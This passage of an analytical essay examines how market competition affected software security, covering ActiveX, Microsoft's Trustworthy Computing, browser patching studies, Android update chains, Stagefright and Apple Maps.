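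Microsoft relied on digital signatures rather than limits on what ActiveX controls could do. A signature identified the publisher and showed that nobody had altered the program since it was signed. If a recognised publisher had signed the control, Internet Explorer ran it without showing a warning. Once installed, a control had unrestricted access to the machine, according to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*.

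A signature showed who had published a program but not whether it was safe. Fred McLain, a Seattle-area programmer, demonstrated this in June 1996 with a control called Exploder, which shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer. By late August he had signed it with an ordinary publisher's ID. Microsoft replied in *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) that signatures would provide the accountability the industry needed. A few months later the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, showed a more alarming control on television. Wingfield (1997) reported in *ActiveX used as hacking tool* that it tricked the finance program Quicken into moving money between bank accounts without the usual identification number.

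Leach (1997), a Microsoft engineer, conceded on a security mailing list that ActiveX had no sandbox (a closed-off area where a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer). He argued that signed controls were still safer than software from a shop, because nobody could tamper with them unnoticed. He had a point about tampering, but people buy software from a shop only occasionally and usually know what they are buying, whereas any web page can contain an unfamiliar program.

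Microsoft already had a safer method in the same browser. Its *Java Security Issues Addressed in Internet Explorer 3.0* explained that the browser ran programs written in Java, a language from Sun Microsystems, inside a sandbox. Gong (1997), who worked on Java's security, challenged ActiveX's defenders to show how Windows 95 could confine a control to a single folder. He believed Java had the potential to do this and ActiveX did not.

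Anderson's point about platforms courting developers may explain Microsoft's choice. Microsoft was giving other companies valuable space on the Windows desktop, and in return they agreed, among other things, to build websites that relied on Microsoft's own technologies. Controls with the full powers of Windows suited developers who already wrote for Windows, and a sandbox would have made those controls much less attractive. This explanation is an inference from Microsoft's wider strategy. Microsoft may also have found it easier to reuse technology it already had.

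### What engineers knew in the 1990s

A rival explanation is that engineers did not yet know how to build a secure browser, and for some flaws this is largely right. Many of the period's worst flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold and an attacker uses the excess to take control. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security architect Lee Holmes recalled that in the early 2000s the industry was still exploring ways for compilers to block such attacks. His colleague Michael Howard recalled that developers kept asking the same basic questions about secure code. He and David LeBlanc wrote *Writing Secure Code* to answer them, but it was not published until December 2001.

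Ignorance does not explain the other decisions well. Netscape could have had people who understood the problem review its random numbers, and Microsoft was using a sandbox for Java while it shipped ActiveX without one. Microsoft also knew that separate components are easier to maintain. In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) noted that Microsoft promoted this principle in its own development work, but accused it of setting the principle aside wherever following it would have made a Microsoft component easy to replace.

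Engineers' knowledge also depends on what companies pay them to study. According to Howard, Microsoft Research began working on tools for finding security bugs in 2001, around the time two damaging worms hit the company's products. If Microsoft had cared more about security in 1996, some of those tools might have existed sooner.

### After Microsoft won

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 and Internet Explorer 7 in October 2006. It kept issuing security patches in between, but with Netscape beaten it had little reason to rush out a new browser. Whatever pressure had kept Microsoft from safety work in the 1990s should have eased, and the company had plenty of time to rebuild its browser more securely if it wanted to.

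Worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer without help from their users, struck repeatedly in the same years. Code Red and Nimda appeared in 2001, Slammer and Blaster in 2003, and Sasser in 2004. Most of them attacked Windows or Microsoft's server software, though Nimda used five flaws and could also spread through Internet Explorer. Patches often existed, but few customers could keep up with them. The patch that would have stopped Slammer had been out for six months, and Geer and colleagues counted 39 essential patches from Microsoft in the first eight and a half months of 2003.

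Microsoft had begun to change before most of these attacks. Howard recalled that in late 2001 it paused work on .NET, its new software platform, to train the engineers and search for security flaws. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all employees that Trustworthy Computing, which covered security, privacy and reliability, was now the company's highest priority. When Microsoft had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security".

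Many observers doubted Gates. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, noted that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance because it came from Gates. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2002), in *Microsoft and "Trustworthy Computing"*, could not tell whether the company had really changed or was only marketing itself.

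Microsoft followed through to a considerable extent. It interrupted work on Windows for a security review, and in August 2004 it released Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP. The update turned on a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from the network. Windows XP had included one since 2001, but it was off by default. The update also stopped web pages in Internet Explorer from installing ActiveX controls unless the user agreed, which addressed part of the problem McLain had demonstrated eight years earlier.

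### Why Microsoft turned to security

Competition between browsers cannot explain the change. Firefox, the first browser to take a noticeable share from Internet Explorer, reached version 1.0 in November 2004, almost three years after the memo and three months after Service Pack 2. Competition from Firefox does seem to have restarted work on new versions of Internet Explorer, and Gates announced version 7 in February 2005.

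Business customers are the most likely reason for the memo. Howard recalled that Code Red and Nimda made some customers reconsider using Microsoft's web server, and Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) likewise traced the memo to high-profile attacks. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full. In it, Gates worried that companies were slow to do business online because they did not trust their computers. He wanted them to build on .NET, and he wrote that Microsoft would succeed only if chief information officers and consumers trusted it.

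Users' complaints alone had not been enough to make Microsoft act. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that users had been complaining loudly for quite some time and that he was surprised the company was only then listening.

Linux may have mattered indirectly. Businesses that lost patience with Microsoft's web server could move to free alternatives, many of which ran on Linux, so Microsoft faced real competition in servers even when it had almost none in browsers. But Gates mentioned Linux only as another system with security problems. The evidence for government pressure is even weaker. Gates referred to the September 11 attacks and to critical infrastructure, which would have interested governments, but he did not name them among the customers whose trust Microsoft had to win. Embarrassment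 surely played a part, though it is hard to separate from the fear of losing customers.

Weak competition may still have made the change easier. Geer and colleagues, who were critics of Microsoft, wrote that the company used to ship software "at the earliest conceivable moment" but had lately delayed products for security reasons. In their view, it could do so because, as a monopoly, it no longer needed to ship on time.

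If they were right, Microsoft needed two things before it invested heavily in security. Its strong position in PC operating systems meant that delay would do it little harm, but it had held that position for years without starting a programme like this one. The worms then made poor security harmful to Microsoft as well as to its customers. This matches the earlier worked example, in which a company with weak rivals runs the extra tests only if it bears enough of the harm.

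### Monopoly as a security risk

Geer and colleagues thought the monopoly was bad for security, mainly because it created what they called a monoculture. Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, so a worm that could infect one could infect almost all of them. Extra computers were no use as backups if they had the same flaw. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government, and compared this remedy to a farmer growing more than one crop.

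They also argued that Microsoft's efforts to keep its customers made the software itself worse. Tying programs closely together made them hard to replace, but it also made the whole system more complex, and nobody can fully check a system that nobody fully understands. They took complexity to grow with the square of the amount of code. Microsoft's systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones, so they put its complexity, and by default its number of flaws, at 15 to 35 times as high. This is an extrapolation from a rule of thumb, not a count of flaws. (They also wrote that Internet Explorer's code grew by 220 percent a year and its complexity by 380 percent. By their own rule, complexity would have grown by more than 900 percent.)

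The replies dealt partly with motives. According to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003), Geer lost his job at @stake, a security company that had Microsoft as a client, the day after the report came out. The trade group that published the report included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle, though Geer said nobody had paid for the work. A group Microsoft had helped found called the report a "shameless" campaign for those competitors.

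Critics who addressed the report's substance tended to agree that monoculture was risky. Chris Wysopal, @stake's director of research, agreed that a mixture of systems was less risky but thought the report one-sided. The technology writer Jon Udell (2003) also accepted the risk in *Monoculture on the Potomac* but found the report unsatisfactory. Steve McDowell, a chief information officer, objected that running several operating systems in one large company would raise costs and add its own complexity.

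The monoculture argument is mainly about how far the damage from a flaw spreads, not how much a company invests in preventing flaws. Suppose four operating systems each had a quarter of the market and each suffered one worm a year that infected all its users. Over the year, the number of infected computers would be the same as if everyone used one system and it suffered one such worm. But three quarters of the computers would still be working at any one time, which matters a great deal to a hospital or a power grid.

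Dividing the market could also make security more expensive, because each of the four companies would have to pay for its own patches while having only a quarter as many users.

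## Visible security: browsers after 2008 and the patching data

Google launched Chrome in 2008, when most web users were already using Internet Explorer or Firefox. Jo notes that Google promoted the browser on its simplicity, performance and security. Users could notice the first two for themselves, but Google had to give them or reviewers a recognisable sign of Chrome's security.

### Isolating web pages

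In most browsers of 2008, a web page that exploited a flaw gained all of the browser's permissions, so it could read the user's files or install software. Chrome ran pages in separate processes, which the operating system keeps apart, and removed most of those processes' permissions. A page could display text and run scripts, but it could save a file only through a more trusted part of the browser. An attacker who took over a page then needed a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. DFRLab's *Homogeneity and Concentration in the Browser* (2023) treats flaws that allow this escape as more dangerous than flaws that expose only what the browser stores, such as the cookies that keep people logged in.

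Running pages in separate processes let a browser give each page fewer rights and keep the other pages open when one crashed. Users could see only the second benefit, but it gave Google a reason to build this design even if hardly anyone chose a browser for its security.

In Chrome's early design, one process could hold pages from several sites, so a hostile page that took over its process might read another site's data. Google closed most of this gap on desktop computers in 2018, which increased Chrome's memory use by about a tenth. Reviewers measure memory use and had long complained about Chrome's, so Google was accepting a visible drawback for a benefit that few users would notice. But Chrome had more than half of the market by then, so Google could risk annoying some of its users.

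Microsoft was working on similar protections before Chrome came out. It had already restricted what Internet Explorer 7 could do on Windows Vista, and it was developing separate processes for Internet Explorer 8. Apple separated Safari's pages from the rest of the browser in 2011. Mozilla began moving most Firefox users to a separate process for web pages only in 2016, partly because many add-ons relied on the old design. Anderson's point about platforms courting developers applies here too, since Mozilla risked losing add-ons that people used Firefox for.

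### Silent updates

Chrome also installed updates without asking. Firefox asked its users until August 2012, and Apple's updater prompted Safari users throughout the period that *The Attack of the Clones* covers. That study followed 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million machines from 2008 to 2012. Four of the programs were browsers, but Internet Explorer was not one of them.

*The Attack of the Clones* reports that Chrome's patches typically reached half of the vulnerable machines in 15 days, while Firefox's took 36. An earlier study it cites, by Dübendorfer and colleagues, used visits to Google's servers to count how many copies of each browser were up to date 21 days after a new release.

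| Browser | Median days to patch half of vulnerable machines | Active copies up to date after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 97 percent |
| Firefox | 36 | 85 percent |
| Safari | 123 | 53 percent |
| Opera | 228 | 24 percent |

The two measures rank the browsers in the same order but differ greatly for Chrome. In the machine data, Chrome's patches took a median of 246 days to reach 90 percent of vulnerable machines. The server count includes only browsers in use, whereas the machine data also include copies that someone installed and forgot. Forgotten copies matter less, though an attacker can sometimes get a user to open one.

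Silent updating probably explains only part of Chrome's advantage. Firefox took a median of 26 days to patch half of the vulnerable machines when users had to approve updates and 20 days when they did not, although few of the Firefox versions in the study updated silently. Opera introduced automatic updates in 2009 and was still the slowest, but its figure comes from a small number of machines.

The difference between users is a better sign of what silent updates can do. Half the machines with tools that security analysts use had patched Firefox within 13 days, compared with 36 days for all users. Ordinary Chrome users patched nearly as quickly as the analysts did with Firefox, without having to know anything about security.

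Competition over features encouraged this kind of updating. Google and then Mozilla replaced large, infrequent releases with small ones every few weeks, and users would not have tolerated a permission request each time. The same system delivered new features and security patches, so speed and safety did not conflict here. However, the ability to fix problems quickly may have made testing before release seem less urgent.

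### Contests, rewards and shared lists

Hacking contests gave browser makers a public test. At Pwn2Own, an annual contest in Vancouver that began in 2007, researchers won prizes for breaking into fully patched devices. In 2009 they broke into Safari, Internet Explorer and Firefox but not Chrome, which nobody broke into at the contest until 2012. Reporters could explain this result to readers without technical knowledge. The contest was a rough measure of security, because contestants chose their targets and in some years nobody seriously attacked Chrome. In 2012 Google held its own contest and offered up to $1 million in total. It paid $60,000 for the first complete break-in and released a patch within about a day.

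Simple counts of flaws were a worse public measure. *Security Report Ignites Firefox vs. Internet Explorer Feud* (Prince, 2009) reported that the security company Secunia counted 115 flaws in Firefox in 2008, nearly twice as many as in Internet Explorer and Safari combined. Secunia also found that Mozilla responded much faster. A buyer who looked only at the count would have punished Mozilla for flaws that people had found and reported, when a good measure should reward finding and reporting them.

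Google began paying for reports of flaws in Chrome in January 2010. Mozilla, which had paid $500 since 2004, raised its reward to $3,000 that July, and within days Google raised its top reward slightly above that. Few users would have noticed, but security researchers did, and the two companies were competing for their time. Microsoft resisted paying for reports until 2013. Katie Moussouris, who persuaded it to start, has since criticized how companies use rewards. Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* describes the schemes as the norm for software companies and puts Apple's highest awards at $2 million or more.

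The rewards did bring in reports of flaws that the companies' own staff could not easily find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* found that outside researchers discovered significantly different types of flaw in Chromium and Firefox from those the internal security teams discovered. The types that attackers exploited differed from both. The study recommends paying more for the types that attackers are likely to use, and for flaws in development versions, before most people have them.

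Browser makers also shared some of their protection. Google compiles a list of sites that steal passwords or spread malware, and Chrome warns users before opening one. Firefox has used the list since 2006, before Chrome existed, and Safari since 2008. Google could have withdrawn the list from its rivals after launching Chrome, but it kept sharing it. It had commercial reasons to share, since Firefox and Safari users also searched on Google, and it earned less if people became afraid to click on results. Microsoft built its own list. Sharing works here because a list costs almost nothing to copy and protects each additional user just as well, but sharing it also means that Google cannot use the list to win users from Firefox.

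### Companies that share a flaw

Chrome's history doesn't show how much of its security work was due to competition rather than to Google's money or its engineers' preferences. Two statistical studies try to isolate the effect of competition by measuring how long vendors take to patch flaws. That measure doesn't capture work such as Chrome's isolation of pages, which makes a flaw less harmful however long it takes to fix.

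In their 2010 article on competition and patching, Arora and colleagues examined whether a company patches a flaw faster when more of its rivals have the same flaw. One flaw often affects products from several companies, which may use the same code or follow the same faulty standard. The number of affected companies varies from flaw to flaw, which made the comparison possible. The data run from 2000 to 2003 and cover many kinds of software.

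They distinguished two kinds of pressure. The direct effect comes from rivals in the same market, whose customers can compare how long each company takes to release a patch. The indirect effect comes from companies in other markets whose products have the same flaw. The first company to release a patch shows attackers where to look, which puts the other companies' users in more danger. They found evidence of both effects.

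*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, a 2005 conference draft by Arora, Forman and colleagues, estimated that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average and that the threat of disclosure by another affected company brought it forward by about 24 days. These are large effects. The abstract of the version published five years later confirms their direction but doesn't give their sizes, so the figures could have changed.

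The draft also found that companies with larger sales patch faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10 percent increase in sales. This fits the earlier argument that a patch is a fixed cost. It also means that a new rival can slow a company's patching by taking some of its sales. If the relationship holds for large changes, a company that loses half of its sales would patch about 18 days more slowly, which would cancel about a third of the 52-day gain from competition.

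Flaws that affect many companies probably get more publicity, which also speeds up patches, so publicity may account for some of the effect that the researchers attribute to competition. Still, comparing flaws is much better than comparing whole industries, which differ in many other ways.

### Why more browsers could mean less security

Jo found the opposite for browsers. Her explanation starts with a model in which companies give their browsers away and earn the same amount from each user. Some users are loyal and never switch. The others divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is, so a browser with twice the security of its only rival gets two thirds of them. Each company then chooses the level of security that earns it the most. If they all choose at once, each settles on

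s = √((1 − B)(n − 1)a / (n²φ))

where:

- s is the level of security that each company chooses
- n is the number of companies
- B is the share of all users who are loyal to some browser
- a is the revenue from one user, with the total number of users set to 1
- φ (phi) sets how expensive security is, since reaching level s costs φs²/2

Suppose nobody is loyal, so B = 0, and a/φ = 1. A single company chooses no security, because everyone needs a browser and there is no other to switch to. With two companies the level rises to 0.50, then falls as more companies join. The last column below, which is not in Jo's paper, shows the companies' total spending when a and φ both equal 1.

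| Companies | Security of each browser | Total spending on security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Security falls as the number of companies grows because each has less to gain from it. With two companies, one that makes its browser 1 percent more secure gains 0.25 percentage points of the market. With four it gains 0.19 points, and with eight 0.11, but the improvement costs the same. Total spending still rises, but the companies duplicate the same kind of work, and each user benefits only from what one of them spends.

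Loyal users make this worse. If half of all users would never switch, the level with two companies drops from 0.50 to 0.35.

Jo's argument differs from the one about companies rushing to release, because in her model nobody saves time by skipping safety work. The model also omits the premise that quality is hidden, since users can see exactly how secure each browser is and care about nothing else. If she is right, competition can reduce investment in safety even when the main premises of the crowding-out argument are false.

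### Ten years of browser patches

Jo's 2017 draft tests the model on 586 flaws that companies learned of and patched between 2007 and 2016. The reports came from the Zero Day Initiative, iDefense and Google's Project Zero, programmes that look for flaws or buy them from researchers. The programmes record when they told the browser maker, and Jo took the patch date from the maker's website. Patches took 100 days on average and 302 at most.

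She then estimated how patch time changed with the number of browsers on the market, controlling for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, the company and a steady trend over time. With one fewer competitor, companies patched about 5 days sooner. When she used the HHI instead, a rise of 0.1 in the index, meaning a more concentrated market, was associated with patches about 8.5 days sooner.

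Other differences were larger. Mozilla and Google each patched more than 20 days faster than Microsoft, other things being equal. Patch times also fell by about 6 days a year, so two or three years of general progress changed them more than losing two rivals did.

The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo 2024), uses flaws from 2009 to 2018 instead. It also reports that concentration speeds up patches, but less so when a company becomes too dominant. The new dates are mildly reassuring because they remove two years in which Internet Explorer was far ahead and add two in which Chrome was. But the two periods share eight years, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. All the estimates discussed here are from the 2017 draft.

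### How far to trust the browser result

Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 flaws and Chrome for only 32, so the study mostly measures how quickly Microsoft patched one product. (The draft's figures for the four browsers add up to 596, so at least one figure is slightly wrong.) Microsoft was the first company to announce a fixed patch schedule, according to *Monthly Patch Release Schedules*. Except in emergencies, a patch that missed one month's date had to wait for the next. An average gain of 5 days would then mean that Microsoft patched between one in five and one in six flaws a month earlier, and many changes inside the company could have caused that.

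The measure of competition is also weak. Jo counts a browser as a competitor if it has more than 0.5 percent of the market. By this measure there were between four and eight competitors over the decade, but the four largest browsers together always had more than 80 percent of users. The count falls by one when a small browser slips from 0.6 to 0.4 percent, a change that Microsoft's engineers are unlikely to have noticed. The HHI does not have this problem because such a small change in market share barely affects it.

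Another problem is that the number of browsers varies only over time. It is the same for every flaw reported in a given quarter, so ten years of data contain at most 40 separate readings of competition, not 586. Anything else that changed in the same quarters could explain the result. Jo's margin of error already runs from about 1 to 10 days, and accounting for the smaller number of readings would probably widen it.

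Her results on dominance need even more care, because the estimated effect depends on the number of companies in the market. In one set of estimates, a browser with at least 40 percent of the market takes 5.939 × 1.298⁻ⁿ times as long to patch as a similar browser that isn't dominant, where n is the number of companies. With the average of 6.8 companies, the ratio is 1.01, or practically no difference. With four companies it is 2.09, so the dominant browser takes about twice as long, and with eight it is 0.74, so the dominant browser is faster. The first coefficient, 5.939, applies on its own only to a market with no companies, so it doesn't mean that dominant browsers take almost six times as long to patch.

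The doubling depends heavily on the statistical method. Jo's ordinary linear regression, run on the same flaws, implies that a dominant browser is only about 7 days slower when there are four companies and about 18 days faster when there are 6.8. Neither coefficient behind these figures is statistically significant. The estimates that produce the doubling also imply that companies took longer to patch more severe flaws and became slower over the decade. This contradicts her main results, so it would be unwise to rely on these estimates.

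Jo's model doesn't clearly predict that a dominant company will be slower to patch than its rivals. Loyal users leave fewer people for any company to win over, which weakens every company's incentive equally. In the model, a company whose browser has a huge loyal following chooses the same level of security as a small newcomer.

The best-supported finding is that having more browsers on the market over these years did not make companies patch faster, and may have made them a little slower.

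### What public disclosure does

The largest effect in Jo's draft concerns the timing of public disclosure rather than the number of browsers. Companies patched a flaw about 49 days sooner when the public learned of it within the disclosure programme's normal waiting period than when disclosure came later. The waiting periods were three months for Project Zero, four for the Zero Day Initiative and six for iDefense.

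Some of this effect probably comes from fast patching causing early disclosure, since the programmes usually publish the details of a flaw once a patch is out. *The Attack of the Clones* found that patching began within a week before or after disclosure for 77 percent of flaws. Companies and researchers often agree on a date, so the close timing cannot show whether disclosure caused patching or patching caused disclosure.

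Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) give stronger evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They estimated how likely a company that has not yet released a patch is to do so at any moment, and found that disclosure multiplies this likelihood by nearly two and a half. If a company had a 1 percent chance of releasing its patch on any given day, it would have an even chance of releasing it within about 69 days. At 2.5 percent a day, that would fall to about 27 days. In an earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2005), they estimated that immediate disclosure brings a patch forward by almost 29 days.

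Disclosure affects both the hidden-quality and harm-to-others premises. Customers learn that the product has a flaw and can see how long the company takes to fix it. Attackers learn of the flaw too, so delay becomes more dangerous for users and more embarrassing for the company. Policymakers have to decide whether the benefits of disclosure justify the extra attacks.

### How both studies can be right

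de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, call the evidence mixed and cite these two studies on opposite sides. But the studies ask different questions. Arora and colleagues asked what happens when more companies have the same flaw. Jo asked what happens when more companies offer a browser, whether or not they have any flaws in common.

When only one company's product has a particular flaw, competition could slow the repair. If the flaw is only in Internet Explorer, for example, Firefox cannot patch it first, and customers have nothing to compare with Microsoft's 100 days. Having more rivals then adds little scrutiny but reduces what any one company can gain from being more secure. When several companies share a flaw, competition would speed up repairs, because each company's delay becomes visible and the first patch puts the other companies' users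 at risk.

Chrome and Safari both used the open-source engine WebKit to display pages, so they sometimes shared flaws. *The Attack of the Clones* covers seven flaws that affected both browsers, and Chrome patched six of them first. Across all 80 flaws in the study that two programs shared, the median gap between the patches was 11 days and the longest was 118. Competition does not guarantee that every company will patch a shared flaw quickly, and users of the slower product are in more danger during the gap.

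Jo's data always include at least four browsers, so they cannot show what happens when a company has no serious rival, which is the worst case in her model. The years when Microsoft left Internet Explorer 6 without a successor fit this prediction, although Microsoft kept patching it.

De Cornière and Taylor's model suggests that the disagreement does not come from how companies earn money, even though browsers are free and much of the software in the earlier study was not. In their model, hackers prefer large targets, so each new user makes a product slightly more dangerous for the others. Companies that charge for their products therefore have less reason to cut prices to grow. Better security would give them more reason to do so and lead to lower prices, so they hold back on security. Companies that earn money from advertising have no price to cut. They use security to attract the users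 who understand it, and may even invest more than is best for society.

On this account, competition should improve the security of free browsers more than that of paid software, yet the two studies found roughly the reverse. The conflict is only partial, because de Cornière and Taylor compare two companies with one, while Jo compares eight with four. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, the result for free products also depends on how many users can recognise good security and how much advertising revenue each user brings.

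The market has since moved towards the situation that Arora and colleagues studied. Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on Chromium in 2020, as several smaller companies had already done, so one flaw in Google's code can now affect many competing browsers. When Google publishes a patch, the other companies have to pass it on before attackers work out which flaw it fixes. They have a strong reason to be quick, but they depend on Google to write most of the patches.

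## Launch dates and divided responsibility: iPhone and Android

Companies that build browsers on Google's code have to wait for Google's patches. Most Android phone makers do too, and their updates also depend on chip makers and mobile carriers. Apple writes the iPhone's operating system itself and sends updates directly to its customers. iPhones and Android phones compete for many of the same buyers, so if their makers repair flaws at very different speeds, competition alone cannot explain the difference.

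Phones are also a good test of the premise that safety work slows a company down. Apple and Samsung release their main phones once a year, and a company that misses its date can lose a season's sales. Apple Maps in 2012 and Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 in 2016 both failed at such a launch, and in both cases some people blamed haste.

### How an Android repair reaches a phone

Jones, Yen and colleagues, in *Deploying Android Security Updates*, describe the usual route of a repair:

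1. Google adds the repair to Android's public source code and lists the flaw in a monthly bulletin.
2. Chip makers such as Qualcomm update their own software, if the flaw affects it.
3. The phone maker works out which of its models have the flaw, fits the repair into its modified version of Android for each one, and tests the result.
4. Carriers test the update and usually have to approve it.
5. The phone downloads and installs the update, sometimes after asking its owner.

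A maker that sells many models through many carriers can end up with as many as 1,500 versions of one update. An Android maker pays part of the cost of a patch again for every model, which undermines the assumption in *Sell First, Fix Later* that a patch is a single fixed cost. If adapting and testing a patch costs $100,000 per model, the cost is 2 cents per user for a model with five million users but $2 per user for a model with 50,000. A maker that competes by selling many different phones therefore makes its own patches more expensive.

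Some Android fixes originate outside Google. Android is built on Linux, a free operating system core that thousands of programmers maintain, and Google has to add their fixes to Android before anyone else in the chain can act. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) found that Android's patches came significantly later than Linux's and Qualcomm's patches for the same flaws.

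Apple's chain is much shorter. It designs the phone, its main chip and its operating system, and it decides when an update goes out.

### Phones with known flaws

*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) provides the best early measurements. It used data from about 20,400 people who had installed an app that recorded which version of Android their device was running. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7 percent of the devices had at least one of 11 known critical flaws. That figure leaves out devices whose updates might have fixed the flaws. A flaw also doesn't mean that anyone attacked the phone, and Google's checks on apps in its store blocked some possible attacks. Still, devices received only 1.26 updates a year on average.

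Owners were not the main cause of the delay. Once a new version appeared on a particular model, half of the devices of that model had it within 30 days. A new version of Android took 350 days to reach half of all devices. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was the phone makers. (Google partly funded the study, according to Android Authority's *Study finds 87% of Android devices are insecure* (2015), which is worth knowing because the conclusion suits Google.)

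They gave each maker a score out of ten:

score = 4f + 3u + 6/(1 + eᵐ)

where:

- f is the share of devices free of the known flaws
- u is the share of devices running the newest version that the maker has shipped on any device
- m is the average number of known flaws that the maker has not yet repaired on any of its devices

Google's Nexus phones and tablets did much better than other Android devices. Other companies manufactured them, but Google supplied the updates.

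| | Nexus | Other Android devices |
|---|---|---|
| Free of the known flaws (f) | 39 percent | 10 percent |
| Running the newest version (u) | 48 percent | 2 percent |
| Flaws not repaired on any device (m) | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Score | 5.17 | 2.70 |

The last term of the formula is about 2.2 for both groups, so the whole difference comes from f and u. This means that at least one device in each group usually had the repair, but far more Nexus owners received it.

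Samsung's phones allow a closer comparison. The Galaxy Nexus, which Samsung built and Google updated, scored 4.71. The Galaxy S III, which Samsung built and updated itself, scored 0.58, although it was one of the best-selling phones in the world. The phones came out at different times, so they did not face quite the same flaws, but the gap is very large for two products from one manufacturer.

Samsung had many rivals, and the data include 301 phone makers, but competition among them did not produce prompt repairs. Thomas and colleagues compared the market to Akerlof's market for lemons, because a maker knows whether it will keep a phone updated and the buyer does not. This evidence does not show that Samsung would have done more with fewer rivals. But Nexus phones were sold in the same market and their owners got more repairs, so the number of competitors cannot explain the difference, and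 who was responsible for the updates is a better explanation.

The study had no data on iPhones, so it does not establish that they were safer still. The slides that Thomas and colleagues presented with the paper list "Apple's model is more secure" only as a hypothesis.

### Stagefright

In April 2015 Joshua Drake, a researcher at the security company Zimperium, told Google about serious flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that processes audio and video. An attacker who knew only a phone's number could send it a video message that ran the attacker's code. In the worst case the owner did not have to open the message, and the attacker could delete it before the owner saw it. Avraham, Drake and Bassen (2015), in *Experts Found a Unicorn in the Heart of Android*, estimated that 950 million devices were vulnerable. (Zimperium sells protection for phones, so it had a reason to stress the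 danger.)

Drake sent patches with his report, and Google added them to its internal code within 48 hours. But when Zimperium announced the flaws in late July, phone makers still had to deliver the patches, and Avraham and colleagues thought that devices more than 18 months old were unlikely to get them. Firefox was also vulnerable, but Mozilla had already released a fix, which it could do without going through a phone maker or carrier.

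On 5 August Google began sending monthly security updates to Nexus devices. Google promised to continue them for up to three years after a device first went on sale, according to PhoneArena's *Google commits to launching Android security updates for Nexus devices*. Samsung (2015) announced roughly monthly updates on the same day and said recent security problems had made it rethink its approach. LG made a similar promise that week. Trend Micro's *Stagefright 2.0 Spotted, Google Releases Security Update for Nexus* reported that HTC's president called guaranteed monthly updates "unrealistic" because carriers had to approve them.

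The companies acted almost together, after a scandal. Rivalry may have made it awkward for LG to stay silent once Samsung had made its promise, but it cannot explain why Google and Samsung acted that week and not a year earlier, since they had been rivals all along. Both had known since at least the spring, or could easily have known, that their phones were hard to repair quickly, but they acted in August, when their customers knew it too.

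The hurry led to an incomplete fix. On 13 August the security firm Exodus Intelligence wrote that attackers could still exploit one of the flaws on patched phones, according to eWeek's *Android's Stagefright Flaw Returns, Google Issues Patch* (2015).

### What became of the monthly promise

Jones and colleagues collected 1,867 update announcements from the four largest American carriers between August 2015 and December 2019. The average model received 35 percent of Google's monthly updates, or about four a year. Each update includes earlier patches, so owners who missed a month had to wait for their next update to catch up. Updates became much rarer once a model was about three years old.

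When makers and carriers did release an update, they typically did so 24 days after Google's bulletin, and this delay hardly changed in four years. Phones then took a median of 11 more days to install it, though the true delay was probably shorter, because this figure comes from visits to a social network that people opened about once every six days. Makers and carriers were no quicker to release updates that fixed more severe flaws.

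How soon a phone got updates depended partly on its carrier. Motorola's phones typically got an update after 10 days on T-Mobile and after 37 days on AT&T. Samsung phones tied to one carrier received updates about four days sooner than the same models sold unlocked, perhaps because carriers pressed Samsung to look after popular phones.

Google also made the chain easier to manage through Project Treble, which separated Android from the software written for each chip so that a phone maker could update one without waiting for changes to the other. Phones with Treble received updates 7 days sooner on average, though updates still took 19 days.

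The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to study the problem in May 2016 by sending questions to eight phone makers, including Apple, Google and Samsung. Its report, published in February 2018, found that support ranged from no updates to many years of them, and that it varied widely even among phones that cost the same or came from the same company. Buyers had trouble identifying well-supported phones because makers said little about support before the sale.

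This is strong evidence for the hidden-quality premise, and the makers often knew little more than their customers. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, many makers did not keep regular records of their updates. Some told the FTC that they couldn't promise a fixed support period because they couldn't predict market conditions. Companies that controlled their own operating systems tended to commit to longer support. The FTC attributed this to lower costs, since those companies did not have to adapt each fix to a customised system.

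### Apple Maps

Until 2012 the iPhone's built-in map app used Google's maps. Apple replaced them with its own in iOS 6, released that September, and users soon found missing roads and places in the wrong location. Within days Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised and suggested that customers use other companies' maps in the meantime. Scientific American's *Apple CEO* printed his letter.

The errors could also be dangerous. In December, Victoria Police (2012) in Australia warned drivers not to rely on the app to reach the town of Mildura. It had sent people into a national park with no water supply, where temperatures can reach 46°C, and some were stranded for up to 24 hours.

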